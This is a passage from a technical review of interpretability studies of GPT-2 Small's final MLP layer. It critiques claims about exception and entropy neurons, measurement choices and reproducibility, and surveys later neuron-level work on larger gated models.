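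The April paper summarises the account in pseudocode, where the three tiers run only "if exception". Balogh says the pseudocode describes patterns of activity and is not a literal causal program. The "if exception" condition is a problem even in a description, because most of these neurons fire about as often on other tokens. When 11.2123 is strongly active, the firing rate of 11.611 rises only from 67.2% to 71.8%, and most of the other neurons fire between 0.98 and 1.01 times as often as usual. The four Core neurons besides 11.2123 fire on at least 90% of exception tokens, so they must fire on a similar share of other tokens. The consensus neurons that Balogh lists in this comparison also barely change, which is hard to reconcile with the March gradient.

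A similar doubt applies to the description of the Core as one "fused" neuron. The evidence is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both neurons fire divided by the number where at least one does. It is at least 0.91 for every pair in the Core and reaches 0.998. Balogh points out that two independent neurons that each fired 95% of the time would score only 0.90. But if each fired 99.9% of the time, they would score 0.998. Balogh gives the Core's firing rates only as a range, 90–100%, so the highest score may only reflect that both neurons are almost always on.

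In one example of how the tiers are supposed to work together, the prompt is about astronauts landing somewhere in 1969, and the model already favours "moon" before layer 11. Adding the Core's output shifts the prediction to "the", adding the Differentiators suppresses some wrong candidates, and adding all the remaining neurons brings back "moon". Balogh found this sequence in 10 of 12 prompts. The real model adds all these vectors at once, however, so the intermediate shift to "the" appears only because Balogh added them in that order.

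### Whether the layer does harm at high consensus

Balogh argues that the layer helps when consensus is low and actively hurts when it is high. The measure is the average change that the layer makes to the probability of the correct next token. This falls from +18.7 percentage points when no consensus neurons fire to +1.4 points when four do, and turns negative at five (−0.4 points). At seven it is −2.0 points. All the confidence intervals exclude zero. (The April paper counts firing differently, so its consensus levels don't line up with those in the table above.)

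The crossover is clear on this measure, but perplexity shows the opposite effect at full consensus, where removing the layer raises it by 10.1%. The two measures can disagree because improving a very bad prediction may barely raise the average probability while greatly reducing the average loss, which determines perplexity. Suppose that the layer lowers the correct token's probability from 90% to 80% at one position and raises it from 1% to 5% at another. The average probability falls from 45.5% to 42.5%, and the average loss falls from 2.36 to 1.61 nats.

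At full consensus, the layer also helps the top prediction more often than it hurts it, moving the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. The April figures, weighted by token count, show that the layer lowers the correct token's probability by an average of about one percentage point over the whole text. By that measure the model would do better without its last MLP layer, even though removing the layer raises overall perplexity by 16.9%.

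Balogh suggests skipping the layer on full-consensus tokens to save computation and improve predictions, but leaves the overall effect on perplexity to future work. Based on the March figures, doing so would raise perplexity over the whole text by an estimated 2.5%. The saving in computation might still be worthwhile, but predictions would be worse by the usual measure.

Balogh also tested whether neuron 11.2123 responds when a reader would have to reinterpret a sentence. In one of the 15 sentence pairs, a dog either "struggled" or "scratched" directly before the words "the vet took off the muzzle". After "scratched", a reader could at first think the dog scratched the vet. Average activation was nearly the same in both versions (0.102 and 0.105), so the neuron doesn't seem to track this kind of ambiguity.

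The accompanying claim about GPT-2 is less well supported. Balogh reports that verbs like "scratched" increased the surprisal of the later word in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits. The values printed for the individual pairs give 8 out of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits, which is close to no effect.

### The knowledge-neuron test

Balogh applied the integrated-gradients method of Dai and colleagues to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of these were among the 27 named neurons. A random selection of 20 neurons would include an average of 0.18 named neurons, so they appear about 41 times as often as expected by chance (the paper reports 36.5).

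The repetition across prompts is more telling, because eight of the named neurons, including 11.2, 11.1611 and 11.2600, each appeared in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank highly on a prompt about the chemical symbol for gold. Such overlaps were rare in BERT.

Balogh then zeroed the top 20 neurons on each prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and it rose on 17 of the 20 prompts. It should have fallen if these neurons stored the fact. Removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that attention delivers the fact to the residual stream, while these neurons interfere by pushing the output towards function words. On this view they are "routing" neurons, which strongly influence the answer without storing it.

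The rise may not support that conclusion, because zeroing neurons with high positive scores should normally make the correct answer less likely. Balogh may have ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, though the paper does not specify this. The top 20 would then include neurons that suppress the answer, which would not count as knowledge neurons under the original method. Alternatively, the neurons may interact, so that removing 20 together has a different effect from removing each one separately.

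Balogh also doesn't describe using the filtering steps that left Dai and colleagues with about four neurons per fact. A fixed list of 20 neurons from a single layer may include many that those steps would have removed.

A separate test supports Balogh's view that this layer does not retrieve facts by itself. On 160 factual prompts, Balogh summed the unnamed neurons' outputs and checked which tokens the sum favoured. The correct answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, mostly where the context left few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For France's capital, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, compared with fifth in the full model. The result applies only to the last layer, so facts could still enter the residual stream from earlier MLP layers, and Balogh accepts evidence that middle layers promote correct answers.

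Balogh acknowledges several weaknesses. Attribution selects influential neurons, and the named neurons are influential almost by definition, so a comparison with equally influential neurons would give a smaller enrichment than 41. The study tested only one model, and its ordinary text came only from Wikipedia. Balogh also tried copying the top 20 activations from one country's prompt to another's. This never transferred the capital, but the test covered only five pairs, and Balogh treats the result as an illustration.

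## Repeating the measurements: where results agree, conflict or fail

Stolfo and colleagues chose six entropy neurons in layer 11 by their weights, and Balogh chose 27 neurons in the same layer mostly by when they fire. Five neurons are on both lists. If both lists had been picked at random from the layer's 3,072 neurons, they would share about 0.05 neurons on average (6 × 27 / 3,072). Neither of Balogh's papers on this layer cites Stolfo and colleagues, so Balogh's list probably doesn't derive from theirs.

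| Neuron | Stolfo and colleagues | Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2123 | Entropy neuron | Core; indicates exceptions |
| 11.1611 | Entropy neuron | Core; resets the vocabulary |
| 11.2910 | Entropy neuron | Core; resets the vocabulary |
| 11.584 | Entropy neuron | Differentiator; half of a "suppression pair" |
| 11.2378 | Entropy neuron; hedges on repeated text | Differentiator; the other half of the pair |
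| 11.2870 | Entropy neuron; fires early in a repetition | Not named |

The 0.05 figure makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because both methods tend to pick neurons that write long vectors. A fairer baseline would include only those neurons. Even so, the two studies largely agree on which neurons stand out but disagree on what they do.

### One explanation for both sets of results

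Balogh's five Core neurons produce 54% of the layer's output norm on exception tokens, but zeroing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. This may be because three of them are entropy neurons, whose long output vectors barely change any logit directly and mainly make the whole prediction more or less confident. Neither Balogh's study nor the work on entropy neurons tested this explanation.

A small change in confidence raises the average loss only slightly if the model is well calibrated. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, matching their true frequencies. Multiplying the logits by 1.2 changes the probabilities to 64%, 28% and 8%. The loss at each position changes by an average of 0.09 nats, but it falls when the first token comes next and rises otherwise, so the average loss rises by only 0.006 nats. Stolfo and colleagues measured absolute changes in loss,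 which would reflect the 0.09 nats, while Balogh measured perplexity, which would reflect only the 0.006.

The same reasoning weakens the case for the "vocabulary reset" label. Balogh bases it partly on the tokens that score highest for the Core's output, such as "the", "in" and "and", but some tokens will always rank highest, even if all the scores are close to zero.

Balogh has better evidence in the example where adding the Core's output changed the prediction from "moon" to "the", since pure rescaling would not reorder the tokens. However, the final LayerNorm also adds a fixed shift, which doesn't shrink with the rest. Suppose "moon" gets a logit of 6 from the residual stream and 0 from the shift, while "the" gets 3 and 2. "Moon" leads by 6 to 5. If adding a long vector doubles the LayerNorm's denominator, "the" leads by 3.5 to 3, even though the vector did not directly raise its logit.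 This explanation requires the shift to favour function words, which anyone could check by multiplying the shift by the unembedding.

The other two Core neurons, 11.740 and 11.2044, are not among the six entropy neurons. They may really push towards function words and may produce much of the 54%. I therefore expect the Core to be a mixture of entropy neurons and neurons that push towards function words.

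### A test that would separate the two accounts

Stolfo and colleagues' mediation test works for groups as well as single neurons. For a group $S$, mean ablation changes the final residual stream to

$$x^{-S} = x + \sum_{i\in S}(\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)}$$

where $\bar n_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation. The researcher again measures the loss with LayerNorm's denominator free, then with it frozen at its value for $x$. The two accounts predict different results:

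| Measurement | If the neurons mainly rescale | If they mainly promote function words |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in loss with the denominator frozen | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains |
| Logit of "the" relative to other tokens, denominator frozen | Barely moves | Falls |
| Shift from "moon" to "the", denominator frozen | Disappears | Remains |

This would be worth running separately on the three entropy neurons in the Core, on 11.740 and 11.2044, and on the pair 11.584 and 11.2378. The controls should write vectors of the same length outside the null space. Mean ablation is important because the Core neurons are active on most of the tokens in question, so zeroing them also removes their constant contribution.

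A second way to run the test is to use the GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm that Baroni and colleagues have already produced. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in that model hardly changed the loss. If the Core promotes function words directly, zeroing it there should still make those words less likely.

The two neurons in Balogh's "suppression pair" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.889. They fire on only 6.2% and 5.7% of tokens, so if they fired independently, their similarity would be about 0.03. They clearly fire together, unlike the Core, where high firing rates could explain much of the similarity. Balogh describes the pair as suppressing wrong candidates, but neurons that write into the null space can't single out particular candidates. They could still reduce a wrong candidate's lead by making the model less confident.

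### Two counts of the same neuron's activity

Balogh's two papers study the same weights on the same Wikipedia dataset, but they differ on some basic measurements.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires if | its activation exceeds 0.1 | the absolute value exceeds 0.1 |
| Tokens where 11.2123 fires | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| Tokens where 11.2123 exceeds 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Tokens where no consensus neuron fires | 2.3% | 0.1% |
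| Tokens where all seven fire | 25.9% | 38.1% |

The change of rule probably explains much of the jump from 11.3% to 70.9%, because neuron 11.2123 may often have an output between −0.17 and −0.1, which counts as firing only under the April rule. The April rule also raises the average number of consensus neurons firing per token from 5.2 to 5.9, which fits the smaller group of tokens with none firing.

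It can't explain the row for activations above 1.0, because GELU never outputs a large negative number. Sampling noise is also unlikely to turn 6.2% into 11.3% over half a million tokens. The figure 11.3% appears in both papers with different cutoffs, so one may be mislabelled. In April, Balogh also describes a large group of activations centred near 0.3. These can't be negative outputs, which stop at −0.17, or positive outputs if only 11.3% of tokens exceed 0.1. A plot of the absolute values of GELU's inputs could look like this, since an input of −0.3 gives an output of about −0.11, but that is a guess.

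Some April results also seem to use the broad rule where the text implies the strict one. As a control, Balogh reports that the exception neuron fires on 11.3% of tokens in the trained model and about 64% in an untrained one. Hugging Face lists 0.02 as the standard deviation of GPT-2's initial weights, which gives a neuron's inputs a standard deviation of about 0.55 before training. Only about 2% of activations would then exceed 1.0, while about 70% would have an absolute value above 0.1, so the 64% almost certainly comes from the broad rule. The matching figure for the trained model is 70.9%, which means training hardly changed how often the neuron fires by that rule.

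Attention figures raise the same doubt. Balogh reports that one head in layer 11 puts 45.4% of its weight on the first token overall, 47.0% for exception tokens and 37.3% for what are presumably the rest. These figures are consistent only if about 84% of tokens are exceptions, which is much closer to 70.9% than to 11.3%.

Two of Balogh's tables appear to disagree about how often the Differentiator neurons fire on exception tokens. This affects the criticism that most neurons in the routing account fire about as often on exception tokens as on others. The tier table has the Differentiators firing on 35–88% of exception tokens, but the enrichment table has two of them, 11.584 and 11.2378, firing on only 8.3% and 7.4%. Both tables can be right if the enrichment table counts as exceptions the 70.9% of tokens on which 11.2123 is at least weakly active. Neuron 11.584 would then fire on 8.3% of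 those, which is 5.9% of all tokens. If nearly all of these are among the 11.3% of tokens on which 11.2123 is strongly active, 11.584 fires on about half of the strong exceptions and almost nowhere else.

That would be good evidence that at least some of the exception handler's neurons work as a group, and those neurons would be entropy neurons. It wouldn't support including every neuron on the list, because a neuron that is nearly always on can't fire much more often on exceptions. Balogh has posted code and data for the April paper. Counting how many of 11.2123's activations fall below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 1.0, and above 1.0 would settle most of this.

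Balogh repeated the April analysis at six cutoffs from 0.01 to 1.0 and found no qualitative change, but the criteria were loose. The exception neuron's firing rate only had to vary by at least 11 percentage points across consensus levels, compared with about 94 in the headline result. Co-firing within the Core only had to reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.45, compared with at least 0.91 in the main analysis, and an untrained model reached 0.53. These tests show that some effect survives a change of cutoff, but it could be much weaker.

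The selection of the seven consensus neurons was more repeatable. Balogh applied the criteria again to the 512,000 tokens of the April study and recovered all seven. The text came from the same dataset, and one criterion requires already knowing which tokens have high consensus, so this is more a check on consistency than an independent replication.

### Function words at opposite ends

In March, Balogh described the tokens with no consensus neurons firing as function words such as "a", "the" and "to". In the April results, tokens with no consensus neurons firing were mostly paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, while punctuation and function words dominated when all the consensus neurons fired.

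The new firing rule evidently picks out a different set of tokens that are much harder to predict. In the April model, the most likely token at zero consensus has an average probability of just 5.7% before the last MLP layer acts. The correct token's average probability can't be higher than that, so perplexity without the layer must be at least 1/0.057, or 17.5. The corresponding March figure is 7.7.

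Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest another description of the March tokens. Neuron 11.2123 becomes more active when text repeats, and repeated text is easy to predict. Wikipedia articles often repeat names and phrases. Nobody seems to have checked whether many of the March tokens fall inside a phrase that has already appeared, but if they do, that would explain the low perplexity better than the claim that "the" has a predictable continuation.

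Earlier work on GPT-2 Medium also gives reason to doubt the function-word explanation. Balogh trained a small classifier to decide which tokens need the full MLP layer. Its decisions appeared to separate function words from other words, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.62 depending on the layer. But when Balogh measured how much replacing the last layer with a linear map hurt predictions, the correlation with being a function word was only 0.05. Balogh's list of tokens that seemed to need layer 12 carried over no better to fiction than to other Wikipedia articles, with a correlation of −0.06. Summarising a set of positions by its most common tokens may therefore miss what the positions share.

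### Whether earlier layers share the structure

The March paper reports consensus neurons in layer 0 and several of the last five layers. Layer 7 has one, layers 8 and 10 have three each, and layer 11 has seven. In April, Balogh surveyed all 12 layers and concluded that no earlier layer has a comparable structure.

The two surveys looked for different things. In March, Balogh looked for neurons that fire less on the tokens a linear map fits badly. The April survey relied heavily on whether neurons fire together. Its automatic procedure also fails on the one layer where the answer is supposedly known:

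| | Layer 10, automatic | Layer 11, automatic | Layer 11, known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception firing rate | 38.5% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Highest Jaccard similarity | 0.384 | 0.123 | 0.998 |
| Pairs above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the automatic search can't find the Core in layer 11, its failure to find one in layer 10 is very weak evidence that layer 10 lacks one. By the automatic measure, layer 11 has less co-firing than layer 10. Balogh compares the automatic results for earlier layers with the hand-picked neurons in layer 11, so the contrast may come from the extra manual work on layer 11. A fair comparison would require either studying another layer by hand just as thoroughly or improving the search until it recovers the known neurons.

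### Why an MLP can "hurt" and still improve perplexity

Balogh's claim that the layer is harmful at high consensus depends on averaging the correct token's probability. That average can fall while perplexity improves, because it gives little weight to gains on tokens that had almost no probability to begin with.

A more serious problem is that mean probability rewards overconfidence. If one token comes next 60% of the time and another 40%, a prediction that matches those frequencies gives the correct token an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that puts all its probability on the first token scores 0.60, although its expected log loss is infinite because it gives the second token zero probability. A layer that makes an overconfident model less confident will therefore often look harmful by mean probability, and several neurons in this layer do affect the model's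 confidence.

Balogh's March data support a milder version of the claim. If Balogh weighted the average by the full model's probabilities, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the layer equals the loss that removing the layer would add on text the full model would generate. Comparing this with the loss added on real text roughly shows how much of the layer's change to the predictions is useful.

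| Consensus neurons firing | KL divergence (nats) | Loss added on real text (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 73% |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 45% |

The layer's changes seem less well aimed when all seven consensus neurons fire, but they still help on average. I think this is the version of the finding worth keeping, though it depends on the March definition of consensus.

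### The failure in GPT-2 Medium and Large

In March, Balogh also looked for the pattern in two larger models, using 200,000 tokens for each, and reported that it doesn't replicate cleanly. Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and in layer 35 of GPT-2 Large, the last layer.

| "Consensus" neurons firing | 2123 fires, Small layer 11 | 2123 fires, Medium layer 11 | 2123 fires, Large layer 35 |
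|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 10.3% | none reported | 8.3% |

In GPT-2 Large, neuron 2123 fires more often as more of the other neurons fire, most likely because some tokens activate more neurons than others. Balogh describes this as a mild version of the gradient, but it runs in the opposite direction.

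Neither result is much evidence about whether larger models have consensus and exception neurons. The same index number doesn't pick out corresponding neurons in different models, even models of identical size, which is why Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons by their activations. Layer 11 is also in the middle of GPT-2 Medium, while Balogh's April theory predicts the structure at the end. This test would probably fail whether the theory is right or wrong. Balogh acknowledges that these are different neurons and leaves a proper search to future work.

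Balogh suggests that small models might be forced into switch-like behaviour because they have so few neurons, and cites the weaker patterns in Medium and Large as consistent with this. That may be true, but the weaker patterns are not evidence for it, because the search that found them used the wrong neurons.

A proper search would start again in layer 23 of Medium and layer 35 of Large. It would fit a linear map, find the neurons whose firing rates differ most between well and badly fitted tokens, and test them on new text. Stolfo and colleagues did a similar search for entropy neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium, using weights and effects, and found neurons that write into the null space there too.

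GPT-2 Large could still be a real exception. Balogh found that replacing any one of its 36 MLP layers with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 3.7%, with the largest increase in layer 31. Replacing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 12.3%. If the last layer of Large is that close to linear, an exception neuron there may have less to signal. It would be cleaner to start with the five Stanford copies of GPT-2 Small, which differ from the original mainly in their training run and not in size.

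### Settings that move the numbers

With nothing ablated, GPT-2 Small has a perplexity of 32.3 in the March paper and 31.79 in the April paper. Both use WikiText-103 in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The difference in loss is 0.016 nats, which is larger than the effect of removing all ten Differentiators (0.013) and close to that of removing the whole exception handler (0.020). The papers may simply have used different passages.

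Context length can matter much more. Suppose the average loss is 4.5 nats on the first 100 tokens of a sequence, where the model has little context, and 3.4 nats afterwards. Perplexity is then 33 with sequences of 1,024 tokens and 46 with sequences of 256. A common alternative is to overlap the sequences and score only the later part of each. If each sequence starts 512 tokens after the previous one (a stride of 512), every scored token after the first sequence has at least 512 tokens of context, and perplexity in this example drops to 30.

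Sequence length changes the apparent importance of neurons as well as the baseline. If ablating a neuron adds 0.010 nats, but only after the first 100 tokens, the average effect is 0.009 nats over 1,024 tokens and 0.006 over 256. This matters for entropy neurons, which respond to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues measured their total and direct effects on 256-token stretches of web pages, while Balogh used 1,024-token stretches of Wikipedia, which give a phrase more chances to recur.

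Software also differs in whether it adds GPT-2's one special token, number 50256, to the front of every sequence. Hugging Face sets this token as both the beginning and the end of text by default. Many attention heads attend mostly to the first position, so if the special token is left out, they attend to an ordinary word instead. GPT-2's input is limited to 1,024 tokens, so adding the special token to a full-length sequence means dropping one token of text.

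The first token can also distort mean ablation, because many neurons with long output weight vectors fire mainly on it. If a neuron has an activation of 50 there and 0.5 everywhere else, its mean is 0.69 over 256-token sequences and 0.55 over 1,024-token sequences. Leaving out the first position gives 0.5, which is the better replacement for every other token.

Finally, researchers don't all compare the same version of the weights. Stolfo and colleagues fold in LayerNorm's learned factors and subtract the mean from each neuron's output weights, which LayerNorm would remove anyway. Balogh uses the original weights. Both versions of the model make the same predictions, but the lengths and angles of their weight vectors can differ a lot. For example, if two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are each given the same additional component of length 2 in the direction that LayerNorm removes, their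 cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, even though LayerNorm discards what was added.

Balogh reports a cosine of 0.838 between the output of 11.2123 and the average output of the consensus neurons, and concludes that both push towards the same safe vocabulary. Part of that similarity could come from the component that LayerNorm discards. If the similarity remains after that component is subtracted, the consensus neurons probably write largely into the null space, since 11.2123 writes almost entirely there. They might then, like 11.2123, affect confidence more than vocabulary. A few lines of code could check this by centring the vectors and measuring their share in the null space. The same check could be applied to the Core's 54% share of output norm.

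### How stable interpretability results are in general

These problems extend beyond one author or one layer. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much causal results about circuits change when researchers repeat the measurements. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that produces some behaviour. They used a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, computed the exact effect of every connection for each input, and found that the effects varied widely between inputs.

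A neuron that matters only before " an" will have a very uneven effect, but enough text still gives a good average. The variation becomes a problem when researchers apply a cutoff. If one connection scores 0.101 and another 0.099, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps the first and drops the second, and a slightly different sample could reverse them. Méloux and colleagues created 100 resampled datasets by bootstrapping (drawing examples at random with replacement) and searched for the circuit again in each. They also varied the prompts, the intervention and the method of averaging. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

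They separate variance, which comes from the sample of inputs, from robustness to the researcher's choices. Balogh's April paper measures variance well, with confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of whole sequences. But resampling could not have shown that a different firing rule shrinks the zero-consensus group from 2.3% of tokens to 0.1%, because that requires repeating the analysis with the other rule.

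Other work proposes remedies. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. By doing this, its project noticed that a popular fast approximation to patching was negatively correlated with the real patching effects late in training. For neurons, the same approach would mean deciding in advance what counts as firing, how large a gradient counts as robust, and which controls the result has to beat.

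Shared code helps others repeat a measurement only if it runs and matches the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) examined interpretability research carried out by AI agents. Checks on whether the code executed properly failed 60% of the time, and checks on consistency failed 27.3% of the time. The most common consistency problem was a missing test of statistical significance. These figures don't cover the studies of GPT-2 Small's neurons, but the same checks would be easy to run on them.

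### A reporting checklist

A study of single neurons would be much easier to repeat if it stated:

- **Model:** the exact weights, the layer and index of each neuron, and any folding or centring of the weights.
- **Firing:** the cutoff, whether it applies to the signed or absolute activation, and each neuron's firing rate at two or three other cutoffs.
- **Text:** the dataset and passages, sequence length, stride, and whether each sequence begins with the special token. The text used to choose the neurons should be separate from the text used to test them.
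- **Intervention:** the replacement value, the tokens used to compute it, and the results with the final LayerNorm denominator both free and frozen if the neuron is in the last layer.
- **Effect:** the baseline loss, the signed and absolute changes in loss, and the KL divergence. Mean probability is fine as an extra but not as the only measure.
- **Controls:** random neurons from the same layer with similar firing rates and output lengths, plus a known positive case for any automatic search.
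- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals from resampling whole sequences, and how many of the same neurons the search finds when repeated on new text.

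## Whether single-neuron findings carry over to larger models

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million, and its neurons work a little differently. Balogh searched for the layer 11 pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large but examined the wrong neurons, so the results don't show whether the pattern depends on model size. Better evidence came in 2026, when several groups returned to single neurons, this time in much newer models, after much of the field had stopped studying neurons.

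### Why researchers left neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

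The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns across many neurons, one for each concept. Suppose a model has two numbers to represent three concepts. It could give the concepts directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. A later layer checks for a concept by taking the dot product with its direction and ignoring negative results.

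| Concepts present | The two numbers | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concept A is easy to detect when it occurs alone. When two concepts occur together, each registers at half strength, and all three together cancel out, so the scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together. Each of the three concepts changes the first number, so anyone who studied that number alone would call it polysemantic.

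If models work like this, single neurons are the wrong place to look. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal state $x$ from a much longer list of units, called features, with only a few active at a time:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{pre}$$

Here $f$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt state. ReLU sets negative values to zero. A network this wide could copy its input. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), training discourages this by penalizing the network when many features are active. Transcoders apply the same idea to the step from an MLP layer's input to its output.

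Superposition could also be present in one part of a model and absent from another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because overlapping patterns everywhere would interfere with each other too much and space is scarcer in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, for example, all 36,864 neurons write to the same 768 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

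### Neurons with a gate

A GPT-2 neuron has one vector of input weights. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two. In the common SwiGLU version, the activation is

$$n = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate}\cdot x, \quad u = w_{in}\cdot x, \quad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, with a slightly deeper dip below zero. Gemma's version uses GELU instead of Swish. The important change is the multiplication by $u$, which can be positive or negative.

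| $g$ | $u$ | Swish($g$) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

GELU never goes below −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream but can barely subtract it, whereas a gated neuron can do either. The choice between signed and absolute activations, which already complicated Balogh's counts, therefore matters much more for gated neurons. A rule that counts only activations above 0.1 would miss the second row entirely.

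The two signs also respond to different inputs. When $g$ is large and positive, Swish($g$) is close to $g$, so the activation is close to

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

A large positive activation requires a large $g+u$, and a large negative one requires a large $g-u$. The neuron therefore responds to the direction $w_{gate}+w_{in}$ when it adds its output vector and to $w_{gate}-w_{in}$ when it subtracts that vector. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats each gated neuron as two units for this reason, and Cammarata calls them the neuron's two poles.

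Small activations can be informative too. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B. Its output weights promote "again", and both its input vectors point away from "again". When "again" is already a likely next token, $g$ and $u$ are both negative, so the neuron has a small positive activation that makes the word even more likely. This often happens on "once", as in "once again". The neuron's largest activations have no obvious connection with the word. A site like Neuroscope, which stores only the strongest examples, would have missed the neuron's clearest function.

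### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 neurons. The task was subject–verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" and not "likes". They scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in number and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then mean-ablated the rest and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was

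$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the examples. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the kept units intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. If these give differences of 4, 3 and 0, faithfulness is 75%.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness was nearly perfect, and ablating just those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the right form. Autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units. (The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.)

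Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to how earlier studies tested them. Those studies often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its hidden units, much as the BERT illusion paper did. Switching to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each input. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

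RelP holds several quantities fixed, including the denominator of the normalization step, which Stolfo and colleagues also froze to isolate direct effects. An entropy neuron in the last layer would therefore get a score near zero. This hardly matters for choosing between "like" and "likes", but a circuit found with RelP could leave out neurons that control confidence, which matters for anyone comparing it with findings from GPT-2 Small.

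In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model 50 questions such as "Which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

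Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could carry an answer from one prompt to another. The two results don't conflict, because supplying a specific new answer is harder than blocking one step of a computation.

These circuits are small compared with the whole model, but they are still large. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

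### Learned features that copy neurons

Some learned features also closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for "neuron features", whose input and output vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In the later layers, these were a minority of features but accounted for around half of the feature activations, and much more in some models.

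Neuron features were also more stable across training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random seeds, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The total number of matched features is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if each sign counts separately.

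In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found, by comparing weights, transcoder features that copy these neurons, and ablating their contribution cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In GPT-2 Small, a handful of transcoder units performed the function of many neurons on the greater-than task, and the same comparison of weights would show whether those units copy neurons or combine them.

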